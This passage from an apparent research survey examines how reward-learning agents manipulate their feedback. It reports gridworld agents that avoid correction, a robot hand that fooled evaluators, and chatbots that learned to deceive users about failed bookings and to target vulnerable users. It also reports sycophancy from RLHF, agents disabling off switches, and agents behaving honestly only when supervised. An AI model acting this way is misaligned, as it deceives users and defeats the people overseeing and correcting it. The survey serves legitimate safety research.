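- −0.3 if the father says "doctor" and the mother "banker", because the agent takes the stethoscope and R_B is correct.

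The average is (9.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3) / 4 = 2.45. Going to the father saves the agent two turns, worth 0.2, but loses more than half of the true score it could have had.

The agent would have done better if it had never asked. Going straight to the money has a true score of 9.9 when the mother would say "banker" and −0.1 when she would say "doctor", for an average of 4.9. In this set-up, the father's answer carries no information about the mother's, so following his answer is no better than flipping a coin.

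The size of this loss depends on treating the mother as correct. If the father had been correct instead, the standard agent's true score would also have been 5.2. But an agent that picks its adviser by walking distance will be right only when the nearest adviser happens to be correct.

In the last set-up, the parents always agree, and they are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". The process is then uninfluenceable, and both agents learn to ask the father and act on his answer. The results for all four set-ups are:

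| Parents' answers | Standard agent's behaviour | Its nominal score | Its true score | Comparison agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | Asks the father, obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

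### What the gridworld results establish

These experiments show that the incentives exist in a toy world and that a simple algorithm finds them, but not that manipulation emerges in a large system. Armstrong and colleagues gave the agents the rule that turns a parent's answer into a reward function, and they built the agent's current reward function into the state. The "parents" are squares with fixed replies. Anyone can work out the best route by counting turns, so the 1,000 runs mainly confirm that Q-learning learns it.

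The agents also replayed the same short episode many times. An agent that avoids the parents learned by trial and error that their squares lead to low-scoring states. A deployed agent in one continuous run might have no chance to practise like this, and would have to predict people's answers from a model of them or from experience with other people.

The experiments show that ordinary reward maximisation is enough to produce the avoidance once the learning rule makes it yield more reward. The agent has no concept of a parent or of deception, and it doesn't reason about what anyone would say. Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing the same ideas on common benchmark problems to find out how general the difficulties are. They also ask whether a compromise could be "almost unriggable" while being easier for people to specify and modify during a run.

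### Losing at chess on purpose

The agent that asked the nearer parent had an unriggable process, and its choice was wrong in half of the worlds. An unriggable process can also be wrong in all of them. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess, with a coin flip deciding its side. After heads, it plays white, and its reward function gives 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. After tails, it plays black, and its reward function gives 0 if white wins and 1 otherwise.

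Before the coin flip, the agent can take an action that swaps the two reward functions without swapping the sides. If it does and the coin lands heads, it plays white but is rewarded when white fails.

The process is unriggable because the expected reward function is the same even mixture with or without the swap. The agent gets white's reward function after heads without the swap and after tails with it, and both results have probability ½.

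The agent should nevertheless make the swap, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one. Suppose, ignoring draws, that it would win 60% of its games if it tried to win and lose 99% if it tried to lose. The swap then raises its expected score from 0.6 to 0.99 but cuts its share of wins from 60% to 1%.

Proposition 6 still holds here but offers no protection. The two reward functions always add to 1, so no result of the game can be worse than another under both. The agent therefore never sacrifices reward with certainty, even though it does the exact opposite of what its designers intended.

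The same problem can occur in a milder form. Suppose the delivery robot assigns equal probability to home and office as the destination the user wants, and the user will take ten minutes to reply. If the learning rule allows the robot to flip a coin and treat the result as the user's answer, the flip leaves the expected reward function unchanged. The robot saves ten minutes but goes to the wrong place half the time.

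An uninfluenceable learning process rules out both tricks, as long as its prior describes the coin and the user correctly. In a world where the coin will land heads, the reward function has to be the same whether or not the agent attempts the swap. Similarly, what the user wants doesn't change when the robot flips its own coin.

### What uninfluenceability leaves unprotected

Koen Holtman, a computing scientist and systems architect who works on AI safety, raised the objection that an agent with a fixed reward for smiles might drug its teacher. He also wrote *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), which he regards as part of the same effort to define safety properties mathematically.

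Holtman agrees with Armstrong and colleagues about the dangers of learning online, but he thinks their mathematical approach most likely won't work. Even when the agent can't influence what it learns, its reward can still depend on the teacher's state of mind, and a powerful optimiser then gains by changing that state of mind. Holtman suggests adding further constraints, perhaps through a causal model that represents the teacher's mind separately from the rest of the environment.

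An agent can influence the probabilities of the reward functions or its scores under them. Uninfluenceability prevents the agent from manipulating the probabilities. The agent must still be able to affect its scores, because it earns them by changing the world. A delivery robot, for example, would be safe but useless if it couldn't affect whether a parcel arrived.

The two cases differ when the reward function is held fixed. The child then no longer benefits from asking the mother despite the penalty, so its motive was to change what it learned. Drugging the teacher is still beneficial, so the fault there is in the reward function itself.

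The objection still largely holds, because uninfluenceability isn't enough to protect the person. In the smile example, people can't correct the agent through feedback, because no feedback can change a reward function that has probability 1 from the start. A milder version of the problem arises if the process considers several reward functions that all reward some reaction from the user, such as approval. The agent can then learn which reaction counts without influencing the learning process, and still manipulate the user to get that reaction.

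But the example shows only that uninfluenceability is insufficient, not that it is a "dead end". Uninfluenceability still removes the motive for the pointless question, the refusal to ask and the deliberate defeat at chess. Holtman himself accepts that he might want an agent to have this property.

His earlier work describes a case where an uninfluenceable learning process would help. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), a paper about keeping agents open to correction, warns that a learning agent has an incentive to manipulate people into removing barriers to a higher score. In a forum discussion of the paper, he worried that an agent might addict everyone to an extreme drug because addicted people's preferences would be easier to model. If the learning process ties the reward function to what people wanted before the agent acted, addicting them can't change that function and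 would probably destroy evidence about it. But if the process ties it to whatever people want afterwards, the agent can influence it, so the process isn't uninfluenceable.

Holtman's comment raises a second problem, which the distinction between probabilities and scores doesn't resolve. A process is uninfluenceable only relative to a prior. If people are clearly open to influence, a prior under which the agent can't affect the reward function may include strange assumptions about them. Holtman tried to construct a toy example to clarify this but wasn't satisfied with any of his attempts.

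Suppose the robot with the oversized button has a prior that excludes any effect of button size on what users press. Its learning process is then technically uninfluenceable, and it has no motive to enlarge a button to sway the user, because it predicts that this wouldn't work. But it might enlarge the "home" button for another reason, such as getting quicker replies. It would then treat the extra presses as genuine requests and deliver more parcels to the wrong address.

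## Evidence from systems trained on live human feedback

Most of the failures that researchers have found in trained systems resemble the robot that enlarges its "home" button to get quicker replies, in that the system isn't trying to influence anyone. Training on human feedback can produce behaviour that wins approval without deserving it, but there is much less evidence of systems that predict how their actions will affect the feedback and plan accordingly.

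### Planning and selection

A system can influence its feedback by planning. It predicts how people will respond to its actions and how their responses will affect its reward, then chooses the actions with the best predicted result. A child who knows what each parent will say plans in the same way when choosing which one to ask.

A system can also learn to manipulate its feedback through selection. Training strengthens the variations in behaviour that earn better feedback. If misleading replies earn better ratings than honest ones, training makes them more common, even if nothing in the system represents the person giving the ratings. The gridworld agents learned by trial and error to stay away from the parents.

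Selection by the training process can produce behaviour that looks like the result of planning, but selection is more limited. It can only strengthen behaviour that has already occurred, so it needs many attempts, and the early examples should be visible in the training data. A planner could manipulate someone on its first attempt, in a situation it has never encountered. The remedies also differ, because changing the goal an agent uses to evaluate its plans doesn't change what the training process rewards.

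None of the experiments below ran textbook IRL on a deployed system. In some, a program infers a reward function from people's choices. In others, people's ratings are used directly as the reward, or no person is involved.

### A robot hand that only appeared to grasp

The case closest to IRL is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used human feedback to train agents towards a goal. The agent starts by moving at random, and from time to time a person picks which of two short clips of its behaviour comes closer to the goal. A neural network, which DeepMind (2017) calls the "reward predictor", learns from these choices, and the agent learns from the network's predictions instead of a score built into the environment. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 pieces of feedback.

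The usual way to fit such a network is with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, where the two clips are the available actions and their rewards are the values. The person judges the agent's behaviour instead of demonstrating their own, but the inference works the same way. The agent acts while the network is still learning, so this is online reward learning.

In one task, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a post about the same work, the robot instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, explains that the evaluators saw the scene from a single viewpoint. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene,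 which made depth easier to judge.

The Bradley–Terry formula treats each choice as a noisy indication of which clip was better and has no term for the camera angle. When people preferred a clip in which the hand covered the object, the reward predictor learned to reward that position, and the agent then produced more clips like it, which were misleading evidence about what people wanted.

Selection for behavior that evaluators preferred is enough to explain why the robot learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI describes such agents as tricking the evaluators, but the robot did not need a model of the camera or the person watching. The white lines added to the scene helped evaluators judge depth but did not remove the incentive to look successful.

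This is one anecdote. The same post also reports that agents trained on human feedback sometimes did better than agents trained on the environment's normal reward function, because people shaped the reward better than the environment's programmers had.

### Learners that cannot plan

Selection can reward influence over future data even when the learner is built to ignore the future. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied algorithms that change the distribution of their own inputs. For example, a news recommender scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by improving its predictions or by making its users more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the learner doesn't act on it, and they asked what might reveal it.

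One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current turn but lowers the next turn's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per turn, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to maximise only the current turn's reward, so it should defect. Cooperation represents the unwanted behaviour of giving up reward now to change the conditions the agent will face later.

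With a standard learning algorithm, agents almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which several learners run in parallel and an outer program periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner still optimized only its reward for the current turn, and the rewards were unchanged. But in large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Learners that happened to cooperate faced better conditions and scored higher, so the outer program copied them.

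The agent could act on the incentive even without the outer program. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning with the same short-sighted goal, and in three of five runs the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. If both previous moves were equally common, the agent would estimate defection at 0 and cooperation at −0.5, the averages of the two columns. But an agent that usually repeats its previous move mostly sees defection after defection, worth −0.5, and cooperation after cooperation, worth 0. Its estimates can end up close, so it may never learn to prefer defection.

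Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits another. This brought cooperation down to near the original level in most cases, but cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and very frequent replacement.

In a toy news recommender, the remedy didn't work. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users became more or less loyal depending on how much they liked what they saw. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. It caused more of this shift only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, and caused less below that level.

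These systems are far from IRL, since they infer no reward function and their users are simulated with a few lines of code. Krueger and colleagues also designed the recommender so that it could shift users. The experiments show that making an agent short-sighted doesn't guarantee that it will behave that way, which is a narrower but quite useful result. A company that tries several versions of a chatbot and keeps the one with the best ratings is also running an outer selection program.

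### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed test of selection with language models. The test started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, simulated users talked to the chatbot and rated its replies. The Kahneman–Tversky Optimization algorithm then made replies like the best-rated ones more likely and replies like the worst-rated ones less likely. The updated chatbot went into the next round.

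Other language models played the users and produced the ratings. The conversations started from about 128,000 different openings in four settings:

- In therapy-like conversations, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use, violence or theft. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the chatbot's booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see this. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as though it had never tried, or to talk the user out of the trip.
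- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
- In political conversations, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. This surprised Williams and colleagues because the original chatbot almost never behaved harmfully outside some of the advice conversations, and the algorithm explored only by sampling replies at random. Training apparently amplified small differences between acceptable replies.

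#### How the chatbot singled out vulnerable users

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for the therapy-like conversations, where many real people would value hard truths, so they made only some of the users "gameable", meaning that they gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The text that introduced each user to the chatbot included hints that gameable users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions.

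When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the introductions didn't describe the gameable users as gullible, which means it could identify them from other cues.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why such a small group matters. Suppose that 2% of users are gameable. Good advice gets an average rating of 0.9 from ordinary users and 0.2 from gameable ones, while harmful encouragement gets 0.1 and 0.9. Giving everyone good advice then averages 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.886, and encouraging everyone averages only 0.116. Encouraging just the gameable users averages 0.9, the highest of the three. The gain over giving everyone good advice is only 0.014, but nothing in the ratings offsets it, because ordinary users' ratings discourage harmful encouragement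 only toward ordinary users.

Standard tests mostly did not detect the change. Even when every user in training was gameable, the chatbot's scores on public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) often stayed about the same. With 2% gameable users, the differences from the original chatbot disappeared. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only certain inputs trigger, although here ordinary ratings created it without an attacker.

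#### Mitigations that failed

Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy-like conversations, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the chatbot's benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have become more confident in a chatbot that was still harmful.

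Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then removed harmful conversations before training. The experiments tried a simple instruction, a longer set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. The filters often helped, but none was clearly the best, and harmful behaviour survived, partly because the filters let borderline conversations through. Training on those was enough to make the chatbot clearly harmful in the therapy-like and political settings.

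In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. Williams and colleagues consider this harder to detect. Users will eventually discover a false claim because they have no ticket, but they may never find out that the tool failed if they have decided against the trip.

#### Was the chatbot planning?

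Williams and colleagues had the trained chatbot write out its reasoning privately before replying, to see how it would explain itself. Some of the reasoning reads like a plan to manipulate the user, usually with the excuse that this would be good for them. In rare cases, the chatbot gave an openly harmful motive.

The chatbot's stated reasoning is weak evidence of planning. It hadn't written out any reasoning during training, and language models' stated reasons don't always match what produces their answers. Williams and colleagues suggest that training also distorted the reasoning, so that it justified whatever had earned high ratings. The conversations in their study lasted only one or two turns, which left little time for a plan to work. In exploratory experiments with up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly.

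The chatbot is also further from IRL than the robot hand was, because no program infers what the user wants and the rating itself is the reward. In the formal model's terms, this is close to a fixed reward for smiles, where an uninfluenceable learning process offers no protection. A developer who treats the ratings as evidence of what users want, and updates the chatbot accordingly, still faces feedback tampering.

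The main limitation is that no real people took part. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting was especially unrealistic, because users who took the harmful action always had a good experience and rated the chatbot highly. They argue that the results matter as long as a small share of real users would rate harmful replies well, which seems plausible. They also found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small chatbot. As evidence from real people, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led language models to mislead evaluators about factual and programming questions.

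### How training amplifies agreement

Agreeing with users is a milder way to earn their approval than encouraging drug use, but it is far more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, increases this behaviour. Like the robot-hand experiment, RLHF fits a reward function to people's choices and then trains the system to score well on it. The paper defines sycophancy as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied.

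In their idealised model, training changes the probability of each reply as follows:

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(k × reward)

Here, k measures how strongly training favours high-reward replies, and ∝ means that the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a user states something false and the chatbot can either agree or correct them. If raters choose the agreeing reply 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model assigns it a reward about 1 higher than the correction, because ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1. A chatbot that originally agrees 20% of the time will agree about 40% of the time after training with strength k = 1, and 65% with k = 2, even though the raters' preference is the same in both cases.

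The result also depends on the original probabilities. With k = 1, a chatbot that agrees 1% of the time at first would reach only about 3%, because it rarely gives an agreeing reply that can be selected.

Shapira and colleagues show that, with many possible replies, whether the learned reward favours agreement or correction depends on the raters' average log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting reply, where p is the probability that raters choose the agreeing one. A few corrections that nearly everyone prefers can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. For example, if raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine of ten pairs but only 1% of the time in the tenth, they prefer agreement in most pairs and in 54% of choices overall. But the average log-odds is about −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction.

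Shapira and colleagues also tested several public reward models, networks trained on human preferences. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made sycophancy more common on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher on average and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

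This is again selection without planning, but the system does infer a reward function from human choices. People can also supply those choices before optimisation begins, so the problem doesn't depend on live feedback, but live feedback may make it worse. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters will favour agreement more when they wrote the question themselves, because they are then judging replies to their own mistakes. They haven't tested this, but users who rate their own conversations are in this position.

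#### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that had made the model sycophantic. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary of OpenAI's published account, the company attributed the change to training that gave too much weight to short-term preference signals. A thumbs-up is a short-term signal because a user gives it before living with the consequences of the advice.

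The sycophancy and the withdrawal are well established, but the explanation is the company's diagnosis of its own training. Confirming it would require comparing versions of the same model trained with and without the suspected signals. The episode is consistent with the theory and with the simulations by Williams and colleagues, but we can't tell from it how much of the change came from users' ratings. There is also no evidence from the episode that the model was planning to win better ratings.

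#### Do people really prefer agreement?

Other recent evidence suggests that human raters deserve less of the blame. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. In three large collections of human preferences, they compared how often the preferred reply was more agreeable than the alternative with how often it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

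When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, raters' preferences varied widely between datasets. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare chatbots, raters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values from five countries, raters favoured the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points. So the bias towards agreeable replies depends partly on who gives the feedback and what they think their task is, and designers can change both.

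These findings are compatible with the amplification theory, because a preference that is small on average can be large on particular questions, and training acts on each question. But they weaken the idea that people generally reward flattery.

An AI judge can also introduce a preference for agreement that nobody asked for, which complicates the view of Shapira and colleagues that their results support replacing human raters with written rules or AI judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model with AI judges, using scoring instructions that another model had written for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some of these instructions rewarded responses for avoiding disagreement, even with users who were wrong. For all 20 values, training that emphasised the value produced more inappropriate agreement than training that emphasised its opposite, by 2.95 points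 on average. The researchers had picked these values because they expected this effect, and 20 randomly chosen values gave mixed results.

A chatbot can also adjust how much it agrees with each user without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph user profile just before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 0.3 to 21.4 points (6.97 on average). The profiles and messages were synthetic, so these numbers don't measure how often this happens in practice. But a chatbot that remembers its users has the information it would need to single some of them out, as the chatbot in the therapy-like conversations did.

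### A small model that learns on the job

The experiments with ratings and preferences measured the effect of a fixed amount of training. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) followed small language models that kept learning from their own work, in some cases for a simulated year. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a "judge" had accepted as successful. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulations, varying the judge.

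Most of the models worked in a simulated online shop, where they had to find and buy what a user asked for. In the first comparison, users reacted plainly to the result. The table gives the average score out of 100 on a separate set of tasks after 14 days:

| What decided which attempts the model learned from | Average score |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
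| The model's own judgement | 27.0 |
| The model's own judgement, with the user's comments | 23.1 |
| Nothing (the model never learned) | 14.2 |

Models that evaluated their own performance improved quickly and then declined. Those that also received the user's comments peaked at about 52 on day 6, fell to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5. A model that learned from true outcomes stayed between 55 and 64 from day 14 onwards.

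Kongsilp then tried a separate judge, a small language model that was given the user's reaction but not the result. The judge stayed fixed during the run, so the learning model couldn't change how it scored a reaction. But when the simulated users became more polite, the judge sometimes scored thanks as success. It gave its highest score to a user who hadn't received the shoes he wanted but ended with "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" Three of the five models learned from one to three such failures on the first night. Their scores fell to between 0 and 3 by the next day and did not recover.

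An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. After two weeks, four of the five models trained with it scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 scored by models that learned from true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single polite failure. By day 60, the average had fallen to 14.7, compared with 61.8 for models that learned from true outcomes. The judge was by then accepting only about two attempts a day from the surviving models, nearly all of them correct, and Kongsilp doesn't know why those models declined.

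Across 97 of the 14-day runs in the shop, models that learned from a higher share of failures ended with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). Kongsilp notes that this correlation is partly circular because a model that has already collapsed produces more failures to learn from. The first night's evidence is cleaner because all the models started at about the same level. Of the seven models that learned from a failure that night under one of the separate judges, six ended with scores between 0 and 3.

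In the other set of tasks, customer service, customers couldn't see whether the model had changed their booking or order correctly. The judge read their thanks accurately, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. Over 30 days of learning from customers' reactions, the share of test tasks completed by the larger of the two models, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from 23% to 4%. Learning from true outcomes also reduced its overall score, to 13%, and with only three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The difference was clearer on airline tasks, where the model completed 35% after learning from true outcomes and 2% after learning from customers' reactions.

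This experiment is the closest of these to learning throughout deployment, although all the users were simulated and the models were very small. The judge inferred whether users were satisfied, but it didn't infer a reward function that the model could plan with. Selection again caused the failures, and most of them were incompetence. A collapsed model in the shop had usually stopped buying anything. Kongsilp doesn't report that the models learned to charm users into thanking them. They may have had too little opportunity, because the separate judges accepted only a few attempts a day.

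As with the false bookings and the robot hand, the customer-service failures happened because people were judging something they couldn't see. An IRL system that used the Boltzmann formula would be just as vulnerable, because the formula assumes that people know the value of what they are choosing. A better model of how people express approval wouldn't fix this, because it can't supply the information those people lacked.

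Kongsilp suggests learning from what users do later, such as returning an item or cancelling a booking, because politeness doesn't influence these actions and they can reveal outcomes that were hidden at first. This would bring the method closer to IRL, which learns from behaviour. But a system can influence later behaviour too. For example, if a chatbot hides a failed booking by talking the user out of the trip, the user has no booking to cancel, so no cancellation reveals the failure.

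## Remedy: judging future plans by the current reward function

A planning agent steers its own learning because it scores each plan with the reward function it expects to have later. Designers can remove this incentive by having the agent score every plan with its current reward function. A child who gives banking and medicine equal weight would then gain nothing by choosing the parent who says "banker", because the answer wouldn't change the plan's score. This remedy works on planning but not on selection.

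### Rocks, diamonds and a user

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the idea with a gridworld in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. On each turn, the agent receives

reward = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area)

The settings d and r are each +1 or −1, and together they make up the implemented reward function. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended settings are d = +1 and r = −1. The run starts with these reversed, at d = −1 and r = +1.

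If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects both settings. The agent can also flip d or r itself by stepping on that setting's square. Everitt and colleagues count both walking around the user and stepping on a settings square as tampering.

Suppose the board has one diamond and two rocks, and the goal area has room for all three. The most the agent can earn per turn is then:

| Settings | What the agent collects | Reward per turn |
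|---|---|---|
| Initial (d = −1, r = +1) | Both rocks | 2 |
| Corrected (d = +1, r = −1) | The diamond | 1 |
| Tampered (d = +1, r = +1) | Everything | 3 |

A standard agent maximises the reward it will actually receive, so it sets both to +1 and collects everything. Even if it couldn't reach the settings squares, it would have a reason to avoid the user, because the user's correction lowers the best possible reward from 2 to 1.

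A causal influence diagram makes this incentive visible. It is a causal graph with squares for the agent's decisions, circles for chance events and diamonds for rewards. An agent can have an instrumental goal of changing something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. The gridworld has two such chains:

- action → positions of the rocks and diamonds → reward
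- action → settings → reward

The user benefits only when the agent earns reward by moving the objects. The remedy therefore has to prevent the agent from earning reward by influencing the settings, while still letting it earn reward by moving the objects.

A diagram like this can rule out an instrumental goal but can't prove that an agent has one, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. For example, an agent whose reward function already gave the maximum everywhere would have no reason to tamper. The diagram also depends on the designer's decision to treat certain squares as the reward function, since stepping on them would otherwise count as an ordinary move.

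### Planning with today's settings

Everitt and colleagues trace the remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 described agents that could rewrite any part of their own code, including the reward function. They call it "current-RF optimization", where RF stands for reward function. At time k, a standard agent chooses the plan with the highest expected value of

Σ_t R(S_t; Θ_t)

where S_t is the state of the world at a later time t, and Θ_t (theta) stands for the settings at that time. A current-reward agent instead maximises

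Σ_t R(S_t; Θ_k)

which applies the present settings, Θ_k, to every future state. At the start of the run, this agent counts a diamond in the goal area as −1 in every plan, including plans in which it flips d to +1. Flipping d therefore gains it nothing.

If the settings change, the agent uses the new ones from then on. It might push two rocks into the goal area, meet the user, and then push the rocks out again to make room for the diamond. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency. Whether people can correct the agent depends on whether it takes such reversals into account when it plans.

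If it does, the agent predicts that after meeting the user it will collect the diamond, which is worth −1 per turn by its present settings, while two rocks are worth 2. It therefore avoids the user, leaves the settings squares alone and collects rocks. The agent has stopped inflating its reward, but it now protects a wrong reward function. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would generally want to preserve their goals for this reason. In the diagram, the chain now runs from the present action to the later settings, to the later action, and then to the rocks and diamonds, which the agent scores by its present settings.

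An agent that ignores future changes to its settings plans as though it will always follow its present ones. It expects to collect rocks whether or not it meets the user, so it has no reason to avoid the meeting. Its route to the rocks takes it past the user, who corrects the settings, and the agent then collects the diamond. This works only because the agent wrongly predicted that it would collect rocks after the meeting.

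Whether the agent gets corrected also depends on where the user is standing, because the agent wouldn't make a detour to be corrected. It would walk just as readily across a settings square on its shortest route. An earlier paper, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), describes the same trade-off between "ignorant" agents, which are indifferent to modification and may damage themselves, and "realistic" agents, which resist it. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether designers care more about protecting the reward function from accidents or about letting the user change it. For online learning, correction matters more, which favours an agent that ignores future changes.

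### Three assumptions

These results depend on arrows that are missing from the diagram. Everitt and colleagues state the corresponding assumptions explicitly, and each of them can fail:

- The reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if others can inspect it, because the agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate. An assistant that displays its current guess about the user's wishes also breaks the assumption, since the user reacts to the display.
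- The reward function carries no information about what will happen in the world. This fails if the user's response to a change would reveal something useful. An agent might then alter its settings just to see the response.
- Rewards depend on the state of the world and not on what the settings are at the time. Suppose designers deduct a point for every correction, hoping that the agent will learn to need fewer. The agent could then raise its score by avoiding the user, even if it judged every plan by its present reward function.

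An agent that ignores future changes doesn't need the assumption about information, because it plans as though it will never see the later settings, but it still needs the other two. The privacy assumption is awkward for an assistant, which should tell people what it has understood so they can correct it.

### Which learning algorithms ignore changes

Many reinforcement learning agents don't compare explicit plans, so a designer can't simply tell them which reward function to use. Their behaviour depends on how the algorithm estimates an action's value. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies this when something, such as a supervisor, may replace the agent's chosen action with another.

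Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will take the best available action next, even if a supervisor will prevent it. The resulting policy therefore doesn't account for the supervisor. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually came next, so interruptions lower its estimates and it learns to avoid situations where they occur. Virtual Sarsa uses an action that the agent's own policy would have chosen, and it learns the same policy as Q-learning. Evolution strategies search for the policy that earns the most reward overall, so they respond to every kind of intervention.

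Virtual Sarsa ignores interventions even though it is on-policy, meaning that it evaluates the policy it is following. This contradicts earlier researchers' suspicion that off-policy algorithms, such as Q-learning, ignore interventions and on-policy ones do not.

Algorithms that don't learn to avoid interruptions also don't learn to avoid damaging themselves. In one test, a supervisor could stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disabled an off switch. Agents trained with Empirical Sarsa or evolution strategies tended to disable the switch, while those trained with Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa left it alone. In another test, drinking whisky earned a small reward but made most later moves random. The Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents drank it, while the others tended not to.

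Langlois and Everitt also built an environment in which an agent does a task either for real or in a simulation, and can exploit a flaw in the scoring. Doing the task without exploiting the flaw earns a reward of 2 for real and 0 in the simulation, and exploiting the flaw adds 1. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort the real task, which gives a reward of −3.

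- Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task, tried to exploit the flaw and were caught every time.
- Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody would intervene, and exploited the flaw there.
- Evolution strategies learned to behave honestly in the simulation and exploit the flaw for real.

Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt say the agents that were caught are arguably the most desirable, despite earning the least, because they make the flaw in the reward function obvious.

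These experiments changed the agents' actions but not their reward functions. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the same pattern would hold for changes of reward function, with Q-learning tending to ignore them and some forms of Sarsa taking them into account. But the gridworld agents that learned to avoid their parents were also trained with Q-learning. Their current reward function was part of the state, so Q-learning learned to predict changes to it like any other event in the world. Langlois and Everitt similarly note that Q-learning will avoid the whisky if the designer treats drunkenness as part of how the world works. Choosing Q-learning therefore helps only if the designer also keeps changes of reward function out of the part of the world that the algorithm learns to exploit.

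### Protecting a reward function that is already right

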